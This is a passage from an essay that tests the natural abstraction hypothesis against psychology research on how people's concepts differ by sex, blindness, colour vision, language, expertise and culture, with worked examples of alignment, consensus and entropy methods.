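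De Deyne and colleagues compared men and women. When people produced three adjectives for each of the 42 nouns, the answers of men and women differed significantly for 12 nouns. In the rating experiment they differed for 13, most of which were among those 12. Chance alone would produce about two in each experiment. For example, men connected "oblivion" more with destruction and death, and women more with being unaware.

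Men's and women's associations differed about as often for neutral words, such as "slime", as for words with a masculine or feminine connotation. How concrete a word was made no clear difference either, although 42 words are too few to rule out a moderate effect. By contrast, De Deyne and colleagues cite earlier work in which men and women disagreed about the pleasantness of fewer than 1% of the words in a large English dataset. Men and women may therefore have somewhat different associations with many words and still feel much the same about nearly all of them.

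These experiments are a poor test of Maxwell's objection about academic fields, since most participants were students or online workers and most of the words were everyday ones. Marti and colleagues mention long-running disputes over "species", "gene" and "life" in biology, and over "intelligence" in psychology. They also cite a study in which philosophers attributed knowledge to people differently from all other academics. If training can change a concept as ordinary as knowledge, it could well change the specialised concepts Maxwell had in mind. To find out, researchers would need to ask rival experts about the same cases, and ask each expert twice.

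## Differences in what people can observe

Rival experts usually differ in training, interests and experience, so studying them would not show which of these shaped their concepts. Some people differ from others in one known way, such as being blind from birth. If Harwood is right that concepts depend on the observer, blind people should lack concepts that depend on sight, as with his system that has a black-and-white camera. Wentworth would also expect some gaps, but he expects capable minds to reach the same concepts in other ways, as people did with radio waves.

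The natural latent theorems suggest which concepts people should still share when one of them lacks a sense. Suppose an animal's kind fully explains why its appearance, calls and habits go together, and that any one of the three is enough to identify the kind. Someone who can't see can still observe its calls and habits. The kind is a natural latent over those two as well, so any natural latent she finds there will match a sighted person's concept of the kind.

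Colour is different, because little else about an animal reveals it. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, and someone could know exactly how a swan sounds and behaves without being able to work out its colour. If the theorems are a good guide, blind and sighted people should agree about kinds of animals and what can be inferred from the kind, and disagree most about colour.

### Sorting animals by shape, skin and colour

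Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, found roughly this pattern. They tested 20 people blind from birth, 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and 35 more sighted people online. Participants read animal names in Braille or print. They put some of the animals in order of size or height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

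The researchers recorded which pairs of animals each person put in the same pile. They then correlated each person's record with a group's average, excluding that person.

| Sorting by | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Blind person with blind group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

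The first column shows how much sighted people agree with each other, which is the fair standard for judging the second. Blind people came fairly close to that standard for shape but were far below it for colour. The difference for shape was not statistically significant, though a study with 20 people in each group could easily miss a moderate one.

The last figure in the table is the most informative for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If blindness had given people a different way of grouping animals by colour, the blind participants would have agreed with each other, but they hardly did. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals. The blind group's sorting showed no such clusters, and the little order it had partly followed biological relatedness. So the blind participants seem to have lacked information about colours, and there is no sign that they shared a different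 scheme. Wentworth's account allows for this sort of gap.

Agreement was also better for broad categories than for individual animals. Blind and sighted participants both separated birds from sea animals and from four-legged land mammals, but only sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate texture group. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. But when participants ordered 13 animals by size, blind participants' agreement with the online group averaged only 50%, compared with 81% for sighted participants in the laboratory. The average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, so averaging again hid how much individuals varied.

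Kim and colleagues argue that blind people do not learn what animals look like by remembering what sighted people say about them. If they did, colour should have been the easiest thing to learn, because sighted participants described their colour piles briefly and in much the same words ("black and white", for example), while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. Blind and sighted participants instead agreed most about shape.

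But people may rarely mention something even if it is easy to describe. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a published reply, argues that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People seldom have reason to say that a crow is black. If so, the poor result for colour may show only that the information never reached the blind participants.

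The blind participants' mistakes are better evidence that they worked out an animal's appearance from its kind. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a land mammal, while nearly all the sighted participants said that both have bare skin. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot and 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight, as when more blind than sighted participants (55% against 20%) correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

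### Why two bananas are the same colour

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might believe that "yellow" refers to their texture. On this view, blind people could repeat facts about colour without understanding what colour is.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested the two kinds of knowledge separately in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. The study included 20 blind and 19 sighted adults and used 54 objects, according to Emma Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society. Participants gave an object's usual colour and explained why it had that colour. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind, such as two lemons, were to be the same colour.

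Blind participants often disagreed with sighted ones about particular colours, but both groups thought that two natural things of the same kind were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The pattern reversed when the question was whether two people would do the same thing with an object, such as a leaf or a car, so participants were not simply treating natural things as more uniform. The groups also made similar judgements about imaginary objects from a remote island, and nobody could have memorised those answers.

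Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The participant was wrong about the visible colour, since a polar bear's black skin is covered by fur that looks white, but had a good idea of how an animal's colour might depend on where it lives.

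These results count against Locke, and they suggest that someone can have much the same general concept of colour as other people while lacking many of the facts that go with it. People who do know such facts may not use them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups, perhaps because a colour they can't see is little help in finding or choosing produce.

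### Matching colours without their names

Colour-blind people can look at colours and judge them, which allows a more direct comparison. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent have red-green colour blindness. Colour-blind people grow up with the same colour words as others and learn to name many colours correctly, so comparing the words each group uses could make the two groups' concepts seem more alike than they are.

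Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used a method that ignores the names, called unsupervised alignment. It has five steps:

1. People rate how different pairs of colours look.
2. A computer program turns each group's ratings into a set of points, one for each colour, so that colours that look different are far apart.
3. The researchers remove the colour labels and keep only the distances between the points.
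4. The program looks for the way of pairing one group's points with the other's that best preserves those distances.
5. The researchers restore the labels and count how often red went with red, and so on.

An invented example with three colours shows how this can succeed or fail. Nadia and Omar have typical vision and Tim is red-green colour-blind. Each rates how different two colours look on a scale from 0 to 7.

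| Person | Red and pink | Red and green | Pink and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Omar | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Tim | 5 | 2 | 4 |

To score a pairing, one compares each of Nadia's distances with the distance between the corresponding two colours for the other person, squares the differences and adds them up. If *D* stands for Nadia's distances, *D′* for the other person's, and *m(i)* for the colour that the pairing assigns to her colour *i*, the score is

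Σ (D(i, j) − D′(m(i), m(j)))²

summed over all pairs of colours. The lowest score wins. For Nadia and Omar, the correct pairing scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, the best of the six possible pairings. For Nadia and Tim, the correct pairing scores 9 + 25 + 4 = 38, which is the worst of the six. The best one scores 8, and it pairs Tim's green with Nadia's pink, because for him green is the colour closest to red.

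The real study used 93 colours, which allow more than 10¹⁴⁴ pairings, far too many to check one by one. The program therefore starts from many different sets of rough, probabilistic pairings and improves each set step by step.

Kawakita and colleagues analysed ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had the red-green kind. They repeatedly drew two groups of 128 people and tried to align the groups. The correlations below come from one example of each comparison and use the colour labels. The other figures are averages over 20 attempts.

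| Groups compared | Correlation of distances, with labels | Correct partner ranked first | Correct partner in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Among people with the same kind of vision, the relations between colours were distinctive enough to identify most colours almost exactly. Between the two kinds, alignment was barely better than chance, even though the correlation was 0.66, which would normally suggest substantial agreement. In simulations by the same researchers, sets of distances with correlations of about 0.7 sometimes aligned almost perfectly and sometimes not at all.

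Alignment tests translatability more directly than comparing answers does, because comparing answers assumes that one person's "red" corresponds to another's. Alignment shows whether anyone could discover that correspondence from how the colours relate to each other. The researchers emphasise that success doesn't prove two people have the same experience when they look at a tomato. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* criticises press coverage that suggested otherwise. But the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the information in people's concepts, so it doesn't depend on whether their experiences feel the same.

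A slight difference in the task probably doesn't explain the failure between the groups. The colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to +4 without a zero, while the others used 0 to 7, which could have affected the ratings. But the drop was large, and reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind group, as one would expect from their eyesight.

More importantly, the method looks for a match that works in both directions, and translation may work in only one. Designers use software that shows roughly how a picture looks to a colour-blind person. The software merges colours that a typical viewer can tell apart, and where it merges them completely, no program could separate them again from the result. Like the angler with her neighbour, Nadia can mostly predict which colours Tim will confuse, but he can't make all of her distinctions. The failed alignment shows that the two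 groups' colours don't have the same structure, but it doesn't rule out that one group could express the other's.

All of these results describe groups. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few to align one person's ratings with another's. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 4,000 judgements per person. Until someone collects that much data, the averages could hide stable differences between people with typical vision.

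### English nouns for native speakers of Chinese

People who grow up in different countries have the same senses but different surroundings and languages. *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* (Ke and De Deyne, 2024) compared 83 native English speakers with 69 native Chinese speakers, all first-year students at the University of Melbourne. The students rated how strongly other words were associated with each of 42 English nouns, which De Deyne had also used to compare men and women.

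For each noun, the researchers checked whether a student's ratings were closer to their own language group's average or the other group's. They found at least weak evidence of a difference between the languages for all 42 nouns and strong evidence for 40. Men and women differed for only eight nouns.

The strength of this evidence is a poor guide to the size of the differences. With 152 participants and chance at 50%, correctly assigning about 60% of them to their own language group would be enough for what the researchers call extreme evidence. A small but consistent difference in emphasis would therefore score very highly on this measure.

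Ke and De Deyne also sorted the students into groups with similar ratings, as other researchers had done for penguins. For 13 of the nouns, the students formed a single group that contained speakers of both languages. For most of the other 29, they formed two. Those 29 nouns had 64 groups in total. There was at least weak evidence of an uneven mix of languages in 41 of these groups, but the evidence was strong for only about a third of the 64.

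"Satire" was one of the nouns that split participants. A group of mostly English speakers associated it more with comedy and jokes, while a group of mostly Chinese speakers associated it more with being mean, rude and cruel. One possible reason is that the usual Chinese translation, *fěngcì*, also covers sarcasm. If so, both groups may have concepts of funny mockery and cruel mockery but attach the English word to them differently. Ke and De Deyne can't rule this out, because they tested every participant in English and, as they acknowledge, did not examine how Chinese translations affected the ratings.

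In their study, students with higher scores on an English vocabulary test gave ratings closer to the English speakers' average, with a correlation of 0.47. This does not establish that the gap closes as people learn more English, because the figure covers all 152 students, including the native English speakers. Native speakers probably know more English words and also give ratings more like those of other native speakers, so including them could produce this correlation even if learning English had no effect on anyone's concepts. A better test would look at the Chinese speakers alone, or follow them for several years.

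Ke and De Deyne cite a larger study by Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) as evidence that even common words vary systematically in meaning between languages. This variation fits Harwood's view. It is a problem for Wentworth only if the concepts differ along with the words, and association ratings are a poor test of that.

### Learning from people who can see

Blind adults have heard sighted people talk all their lives and may have learned categories such as "bird" from them. This weakens the argument, which defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis could make, that the blind participants reached the same concepts as everyone else by a different route. The discoverers of radio waves, by contrast, could not have learned from anyone else what they would find.

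Still, the categories that blind people learned from sighted people let them make correct inferences. A blind child who learns that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but only because birds have a lot in common. Sighted people could also have taught her an arbitrary category, such as animals whose English names begin with B. She could learn that bears, bats and beetles belong to it, but this would tell her nothing about their skin. Her correct inferences about birds are good evidence that the world can be summarised compactly and that people without sight can use the summaries, but much weaker evidence that she would have found the same summaries by herself.

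Language models raise the same problem in an extreme form. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), by the same researchers as the colour-vision study, applies that study's method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reports that a language model's judgements of colour similarity can be aligned with those of people with typical vision. In this respect, a system with no eyes resembled people with typical vision more closely than colour-blind people did, even though the latter were looking at the colours. Evidently a system can recover much of the structure of human colour vision from its training data, but most of the people who produced that data had typical colour vision.

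Harwood could point instead to the differences that remain after a lifetime of conversation, but these don't favour either view, because both sides expect people to differ when some lack information that others have. For example, *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differ more when they judge how similar two birds or two mammals are than when they judge places, such as a swamp and a bay. Harwood would have a stronger case if blind people consistently shared a category that sighted people couldn't express, but the colour piles didn't show this. The blind participants who picked out the giraffe did agree with each other, but they used a category that sighted people also have, and they would probably have changed their answer after handling models of the three animals.

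The best place to look for a separate route is therefore among things blind people can get to know for themselves. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked blind and sighted people to express words through silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects people don't handle, but just as often for objects they do. For "banana", people in both groups might begin by pretending to peel one. This fits the idea that touch can lead to much the same concept as sight, though Harwood could reply that both groups handle objects with the same kind of hands.

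## Differences in what matters to people

People who have the same senses and handle the same objects may still want different things from them. A gardener and a carpenter can both know walnut trees well, but the gardener thinks mostly about their shade and the carpenter about their timber. Differences in goals matter most for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because Wentworth expects generally capable minds to converge despite them, whereas in Harwood's pixel game a different goal was enough to produce unrelated categories.

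Testing this on people requires distinguishing lacking a category from having it but not using it by default. If the carpenter lacks the gardener's category of shade trees, he can't sort trees by shade or reason about it, even when that would help. If he has it but doesn't use it by default, he will ignore shade when he buys timber but think of it as soon as he wants somewhere to put a bench.

Wentworth's view requires that people can switch categories when a question calls for it. The strongest support for Harwood's view would be people who can't, and who keep using the categories that suit their own purposes. Both would expect people's default categories to differ, so watching people sort things once does little to decide between the two views. To see whether people can switch, researchers have to ask the same people more than one kind of question.

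### How three kinds of tree expert sort and reason

Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran studied landscapers, park maintenance workers and taxonomists in 1997. All three groups knew trees well, but landscapers choose trees to suit a site, maintenance workers look after them, and taxonomists classify them.

Medin, Ross and colleagues recount in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* (2006) that when the experts could group trees however they liked, landscapers tended to group them by use, while taxonomists and maintenance workers stayed closer to the scientific classification. The correlation between sorting and science ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the type of expert, so the scientific classification accounted for 14% to 72% of the variation. Taxonomists learn that classification in their training, so comparing landscapers with maintenance workers is more informative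 about the effect of purposes.

The experts also did a task that tested which categories they used in reasoning. The landscapers' reasoning didn't correlate at all with their own sorting, and the best predictor of it was how the maintenance workers had sorted the trees. If the landscapers had only their own categories, those should have guided their inferences.

For example, a landscaper might group ginkgos with honey locusts because both survive beside a busy road. But if a fungus killed her honey locusts, she would have little reason to expect the ginkgos to die next. She would do better to check the honey locusts' close relatives.

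This is the result Wentworth needs. It is stronger evidence than sorting on request would be, because nobody told the landscapers which categories to switch to. Harwood could reply that landscapers and maintenance workers share a purpose here, since both need to know which trees will fall ill. That is probably true, but it also supports Wentworth's point that minds with many purposes end up needing the same general categories, whatever they specialise in.

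Experts' groupings don't always get closer to the scientific classification as they learn more. Medin and colleagues cite one study in which expert birdwatchers' groupings of birds matched the scientific classification better than novices' did, and another in which commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish matched it worse. They suggest that the result depends on whether an expert's goals follow the scientific classification or cut across it. A birdwatcher wants to identify species, while a fisherman may care more about what a fish is good for. So even decades of experience don't necessarily lead people to the same categories, at least not to the same default ones.

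Experience can also affect which members of a category seem most typical. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was. The two groups' ratings followed different patterns, and neither group simply gave the highest ratings to the trees most similar to other trees. Wentworth describes a category as a cluster with an average member, but people may judge a tree against an ideal, such as great height, and this needn't change which plants they call trees.

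### Testing for a single shared model

Showing that a group shares a way of classifying things requires a test that doesn't assume a correct answer. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced one in 1986, called cultural consensus analysis. It is based on the idea that if people agree only because they have learned the same model, then how much any two of them agree depends on how well each has learned it.

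Suppose Rosa, Ivan and Mei answer a long list of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Rosa's answers match the shared model to a degree of 0.9, Ivan's 0.8 and Mei's 0.5. If the model is the only source of agreement, each pair's agreement is the product of their scores: 0.72 for Rosa and Ivan, 0.45 for Rosa and Mei, and 0.40 for Ivan and Mei. A researcher who sees only those three numbers can work backwards to Rosa's score:

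√(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = √0.81 = 0.9

With three people this nearly always works, so it tests very little. With 32 people there are 496 pairs, and 32 scores have to account for all of them. Principal components analysis finds the scores that fit best, then finds further patterns in the agreement they leave unexplained. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement the pattern explains.

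Medin and colleagues look for three signs of consensus. The first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, it should account for a large share of the variation, and everyone should have a positive and fairly high score. A group that contains two camps fails this test. For example, four people might form two pairs, with agreement of 0.8 within each pair and none between the pairs. The two largest eigenvalues are then both 1.8, and no single model describes all four people.

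People can also appear to share a model because they all tend to give the same answer. If two anglers each say yes at random to 10% of the questions about which fish help each other, they will agree on 82% of them without sharing any knowledge. If *c* is this level of chance agreement, the correction is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

Observed agreement of 85% would therefore shrink to about 17%.

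This correction reversed one of Medin and colleagues' own results. They asked expert anglers how various fish affect each other, and looked at cases where two species help each other. Before the correction, the first eigenvalue was 15 times the second, which looks like an overwhelming consensus. Afterwards it was 1.2 times the second, and they concluded that there was no consensus. The anglers had agreed mainly because most of them rarely reported that two species help each other.

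### Two groups of expert anglers

The anglers came from two neighbouring communities in Wisconsin. One group belonged to the Menominee, a Native American people, and the other was made up of European Americans from the county just south of the Menominee reservation. Both groups had fished for about 40 years on average, using much the same methods to catch much the same species.

The two groups' purposes differed only moderately. Menominee anglers cared more about fishing for food and often ate the largemouth bass they caught, while European American anglers cared more about sport and usually put them back. Medin and colleagues deliberately chose groups with similar activities to see whether culture made a difference by itself. Their study therefore bears on what people find important in a broad sense, including values such as respect for nature as well as practical goals.

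In the main sorting task, 16 anglers from each group sorted cards naming 44 kinds of fish into piles that "go together by nature". The researchers avoided asking which fish were similar because, in their earlier work, people other than undergraduates had usually replied "similar in what respects?" and then sorted very inconsistently. The anglers could then merge their piles into larger ones or split them into smaller ones. At each stage they explained what the fish in a pile had in common.

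| Type of reason | Menominee | European American |
|---|---|---|
| Biological family or body form | 33% | 62% |
| Habitat or other ecological facts | 40% | 6% |
| Use or desirability | 27% | 32% |

The anglers' reasons differed far more than their groupings. The 32 anglers as a whole passed the consensus test, with a first eigenvalue that was more than seven times the second and accounted for 57% of the variation. The two groups' average sorting matched scientific taxonomy about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 for the European Americans and 0.60 for the Menominee.

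Groups can share a clear consensus and still differ. To look for such a difference, Medin and colleagues calculated how much agreement the shared model predicted for each pair of anglers and subtracted it from the pair's actual agreement. Menominee anglers agreed with each other more than the shared model predicted, and more than they did with European Americans. The European Americans showed no extra agreement among themselves. So the Menominee seem to have had the shared model plus something of their own, which further analysis linked to habitat.

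The published eigenvalues, 18.4 and 2.4, give a rough estimate of the difference between the groups. If members of each group agreed with each other to the same degree, and the second pattern came entirely from the difference between the groups, two anglers from the same group would correlate at about 0.63 and two from different groups at about 0.50. People from the same community were also far from identical, and inconsistency in each person's own sorting would lower both figures. The Menominee anglers varied the most, and in a separate analysis of that group, one man's score was slightly below zero. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule that everyone in a consensus should have a positive score.

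The two groups of anglers may have agreed partly because they used the same common names for the fish. Someone sorting cards for brook trout, brown trout and rainbow trout can guess from the names that these fish belong together. The European Americans' average sorting put the American eel next to the lamprey eel, although zoologists place them in different classes. The two fish also look alike, so one can't tell whether the shared name or the resemblance mattered more.

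### Asking the anglers about habitat

If the European Americans lacked the category "river fish", they should have had trouble sorting by habitat. Medin and colleagues tested this by asking 14 anglers from each group to sort 40 of the original species into piles of fish that live together. A fish could go in more than one pile.

The difference between the groups disappeared. The first eigenvalue was 9.5 times the second and accounted for 72% of the variation, and anglers agreed no more with their own group than with the other. So the European Americans knew where the fish lived but hadn't used that knowledge when they could sort the fish however they liked.

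Something similar happened when the researchers asked how fish affect each other. At first they went through 420 such questions in about an hour, and the Menominee anglers reported effects in 62% of cases and the European Americans in 46%. The two groups reported the same number of simple cases of one fish eating another, but the European Americans tended to think only of adult fish. They would say that walleyes eat black suckers, but leave out that suckers eat walleye eggs. Almost half the Menominee anglers reported that walleyes and black suckers affect each other in both directions, while none of the European Americans did.

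About a year later, the researchers repeated the questions for 34 of the pairs, allowing roughly 30 seconds for each instead of six to ten. The European Americans' average rose from 17.3 effects to 29.3, while the Menominee average rose only from 28.3 to 32.6. The gap shrank from 11 to about three and was no longer statistically significant. With only 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a small real difference, but most of the original gap seems to have come from what people thought of first.

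In the slower test, the difference in the effects the anglers reported disappeared. This doesn't show that their free sorting would have converged with more time, because they had already sorted the fish without being hurried, and the researchers didn't repeat that task.

Medin and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in which knowledge comes to mind easily rather than in what they know. This supports Wentworth, but less strongly than the tree study does, because the instructions told the anglers to think about habitat. People can sort fish by almost anything when told to, such as the number of letters in their names, even if they have never thought of fish in those categories before.

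Sorting fish by habitat requires years of experience, so the anglers must at least have had the information. But they may have constructed the category on the spot from what they knew about each fish, as the second baker could work out whether a loaf contained salt without having a separate concept of salt. The habitat task therefore helps Wentworth with only part of the dispute, because the natural latent theorems are mainly about information, while Harwood's argument is about the abstractions a mind actually uses.

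The way people sort cards also doesn't show all the categories they use. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) argue in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that categorizing is only one of several things people do with concepts. An angler who never sorts fish by habitat may still use the category "river fish" when deciding where to cast. A fisherman who knew nothing about habitat would catch little, so both groups were likely to have this category. A harder test would use a category that only one group had reason to learn.

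### Mammals in Michigan and Guatemala

In a study published in 1997, Alejandro López and colleagues asked Michigan undergraduates and Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the forests of Guatemala, to sort mammals. The students and the Itza' have much less in common than two groups of Wisconsin anglers, but their categories both matched the scientific classification fairly well, with correlations of about 0.5. The students relied heavily on size, though, while the Itza' used a wider range of bodily and ecological features.

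So people can arrive at similar groups in different ways. Medin and colleagues give the extreme example of the wood tick, which responds to butyric acid and so picks out almost the same animals that people call mammals. Wentworth would expect this kind of agreement, because if many properties of mammals go together, a mind can start from any of them and end up with much the same group. But the tick's category presumably doesn't involve milk or live birth, so two minds can group the same animals together without having the same concept.

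The similarity seems to extend well beyond these two groups. Atran, Medin and Ross write in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that anthropological research suggests all societies classify plants and animals in similar ways. This is some of the best evidence for convergence among people, because those societies live in different places and use plants and animals for different purposes. But they all have human senses, which Harwood would point to. A correlation of 0.5 also leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and correlating each group with science doesn't directly show how closely the two groups match each other.

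The students and the Itza' also reasoned differently. When one disease affected two very different mammals and another affected two similar ones, the students usually expected the first to spread to more kinds of mammal. The Itza' often chose the second. Since the Itza' also knew far more about the animals, the difference could have come from culture or knowledge.

In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) gave American landscapers, taxonomists and maintenance workers a similar problem, asking which of two new diseases would affect more other kinds of trees. These experts were American, like the students, but like the Itza', they didn't consistently choose the disease that affected the more varied pair of trees. Experts can think about how a disease would spread, for instance through a tree that grows everywhere. This suggests that knowledge explains at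 least part of what first looked like a cultural difference.

People can also have much the same categories but disagree about how the things in them affect each other. Medin and colleagues describe their earlier research on three groups in the Guatemalan forest: the Itza', Spanish-speaking Ladinos and Q'eqchi' Maya. All three had lived there for at least 20 years, made their living in similar ways and sorted plants and animals similarly. The Itza' thought that plants and animals help each other, while the other two groups thought that plants help animals but animals don't help plants.

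Medin and colleagues suspect that this disagreement, unlike the anglers', would remain if people were questioned more slowly. They think people may interpret the same event differently, so that one person sees a hummingbird pollinating a banana plant and another sees it knocking off petals. People can hold these different beliefs and still share the categories "hummingbird" and "banana plant".

### Trout, whales and overlapping categories

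On average, European-American anglers sorted trout near other desirable fish, while Menominee anglers sorted them near suckers and other river fish. Both categories are sensible and trout belong in both, but knowing that a fish is good to catch isn't enough to tell whether it lives in a river.

Similarly, in Wentworth's account of whales, body shape favours "fish", while genes and metabolism favour "mammal". On AXRP, he said that the natural versions of the two categories are not mutually exclusive, and that once biologists could read genes, classifying animals by ancestry made sense for a much broader range of purposes.

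One objection is that this makes it too easy to call a category natural. If one purpose is enough, a defender can find a purpose for any category that people use. The 44 fish in the Wisconsin study can form about 18 trillion different groups, and an angler with unusual tastes could want any one of those groups for his aquarium.

A comment under *Acknowledge that all of our categories are weird and a little arbitrary* proposes a stricter standard, by which a category is less arbitrary when different people and different AI systems converge on it because it helps them make predictions compactly. This is a reasonable way to look for natural categories, but if agreement is what makes a category natural, then naturalness can't also explain why people agree.

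A better test is whether a category predicts properties that nobody used to form it. Someone who groups animals by whether they produce milk can also predict that they have lungs and are warm-blooded. Someone who groups them by a streamlined body and fins can predict that they live in water and swim well. Both groups pass this test, and whales belong to both. If a group contained only whales, bats and trout, almost everything one could predict about its members would apply just as well to animals outside it.

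"Tree" passes this test even though it doesn't follow ancestry. *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* explains that unrelated plants have repeatedly evolved into trees, perhaps because a small change to a structure that many soft-stemmed plants already have can make them woody. Knowing that a plant is a tree therefore reveals little about its closest relatives but is a good guide to whether the plant has bark and will still be there in winter. Plants and animals fall into overlapping categories like this whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

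The test also excludes some categories that people use, such as undesirable or "garbage" fish, because knowing that an angler puts a fish in this category gives more information about the angler than about the fish. Twelve of the 16 European-American anglers had such a group, compared with five of the 16 Menominee. Unlike the Menominee, the European Americans generally included suckers in it. In the European Americans' average sorting, suckers were grouped with carp, gar and eels, which are not close relatives.

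A category that begins with a human purpose can still pick out a real pattern. Anglers group baitfish by their use, but these fish also tend to be small, so the category helps predict their size, which doesn't depend on how people use them.

Between a quarter and a third of the reasons in the sorting task concerned use or desirability. Some of the groups based on these reasons were natural categories, like baitfish, and others were not, like "garbage fish", so the share of unnatural categories was probably smaller. But Wentworth claims that most human concepts are natural abstractions, and his claim ought to hold especially well for experts sorting animals. It allows for a few categories like "garbage fish", but it would be doubtful if they were typical of how people divide up the things they care about.

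## Differences in how finely people divide things

An angler who dismisses every sucker as a "garbage" fish has one category where a specialist in suckers may have a dozen. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth accepts such differences in resolution, as with words for snow. Researchers can test whether a disagreement is of this kind.

If two people differ only in how finely they divide things, each category in the finer scheme should fall wholly inside one category in the coarser scheme. The categories are then nested. If a fine category straddles a boundary in the coarser scheme, the categories are crossed, and the difference usually needs another explanation.

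### Sorting eight instruments

Anna sorts the eight instruments in a school music cupboard into four piles: bowed strings (violin and cello), plucked strings (ukulele and harp), woodwind (flute and bassoon) and brass (trumpet and tuba). Ben sorts them into two piles, strings and wind, so Anna's categories are nested within his. The next term, Ben sorts the same instruments by whether they fit in a locker. The violin, ukulele, flute and trumpet do, and the other four don't. Each of Anna's piles now contains one instrument from each of Ben's new piles, so their categories are crossed.

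Anna's four equal piles carry two bits of information about an instrument, and Ben's two piles carry one. Conditional entropy then gives different results for the two cases:

| | Strings or wind (nested) | Small or large (crossed) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about Ben's pile, given Anna's | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty about Anna's pile, given Ben's | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Information the two sortings share | 1 bit | 0 bits |

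In the nested case, one of the uncertainties is zero because Anna's categories translate into Ben's. In the crossed case, neither is zero. Most real pairs of schemes would fall between these extremes.

A crossing doesn't show that either scheme is unnatural. Ben was thinking about lockers, so this is a relevance difference, like the one in how anglers grouped trout. Wentworth would find a crossing harder to explain if both people had the same information and purpose.

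Slips can make nested categories look crossed. If Ben absent-mindedly put the tuba with the strings, Anna's piles would leave 0.25 bits of uncertainty about his. But his own correct sorting would leave more, about 0.41 bits, so a researcher who had asked him twice would know that the 0.25 bits were weak evidence that their categories cross. *Natural categories* (1978) suggests that this problem is more likely with borderline items. Thirty students decided whether 540 items belonged to particular categories, and did so again in another session. They consistently counted chairs as furniture and excluded cucumbers, but they disagreed with each other about items like bookends and often changed their own answers.

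Nesting can also be trivial. If Anna gave every instrument its own pile, her piles would nest inside Ben's however he sorted the instruments. Nesting can also happen by chance. Of the 70 ways to choose four instruments for Ben's first pile, six keep all of Anna's pairs together, so her pairs would nest inside a random split into two equal piles about 9% of the time.

A difference in resolution produces crossing by itself in one situation. Suppose exam marks range evenly from 0 to 100, and one teacher divides them into two equal bands while another divides them into three equal bands. The middle third straddles the boundary between the halves, so knowing which third a student is in leaves, on average, a third of a bit of uncertainty about her half. The teachers have the same information and the same purpose. But the marks don't form clumps, so a teacher who adds a band has to move the existing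 boundary to keep the bands equal.

If the marks fell into six clumps, like the points in Wentworth's picture, both teachers would have good reason not to split any clump. Anyone who could tell all six apart could then describe either teacher's bands as groups of clumps. Nested categories are therefore some evidence that a domain has the discrete structure Wentworth expects, provided the nesting isn't trivial.

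### Bird experts and dog experts

Most people who see a picture of a robin call it a bird, not a robin or an animal. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) calls this middle level of a hierarchy the basic level. When people list features, they list many more for "chair" than for "furniture", but add few new ones for "kitchen chair". They are also fastest to confirm what something is at the basic level.

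Eleanor Rosch thought this level depended on bundles of features in the world as people perceive it. Wings go with feathers much more often than with fur, for example, so "bird" carries a lot of information. This is close to Wentworth's idea of a cluster. But one participant in the 1976 study, an airplane mechanic, answered questions about airplanes quite differently from everyone else. Rosch and her colleagues suspected that knowledge could change which level mattered most.

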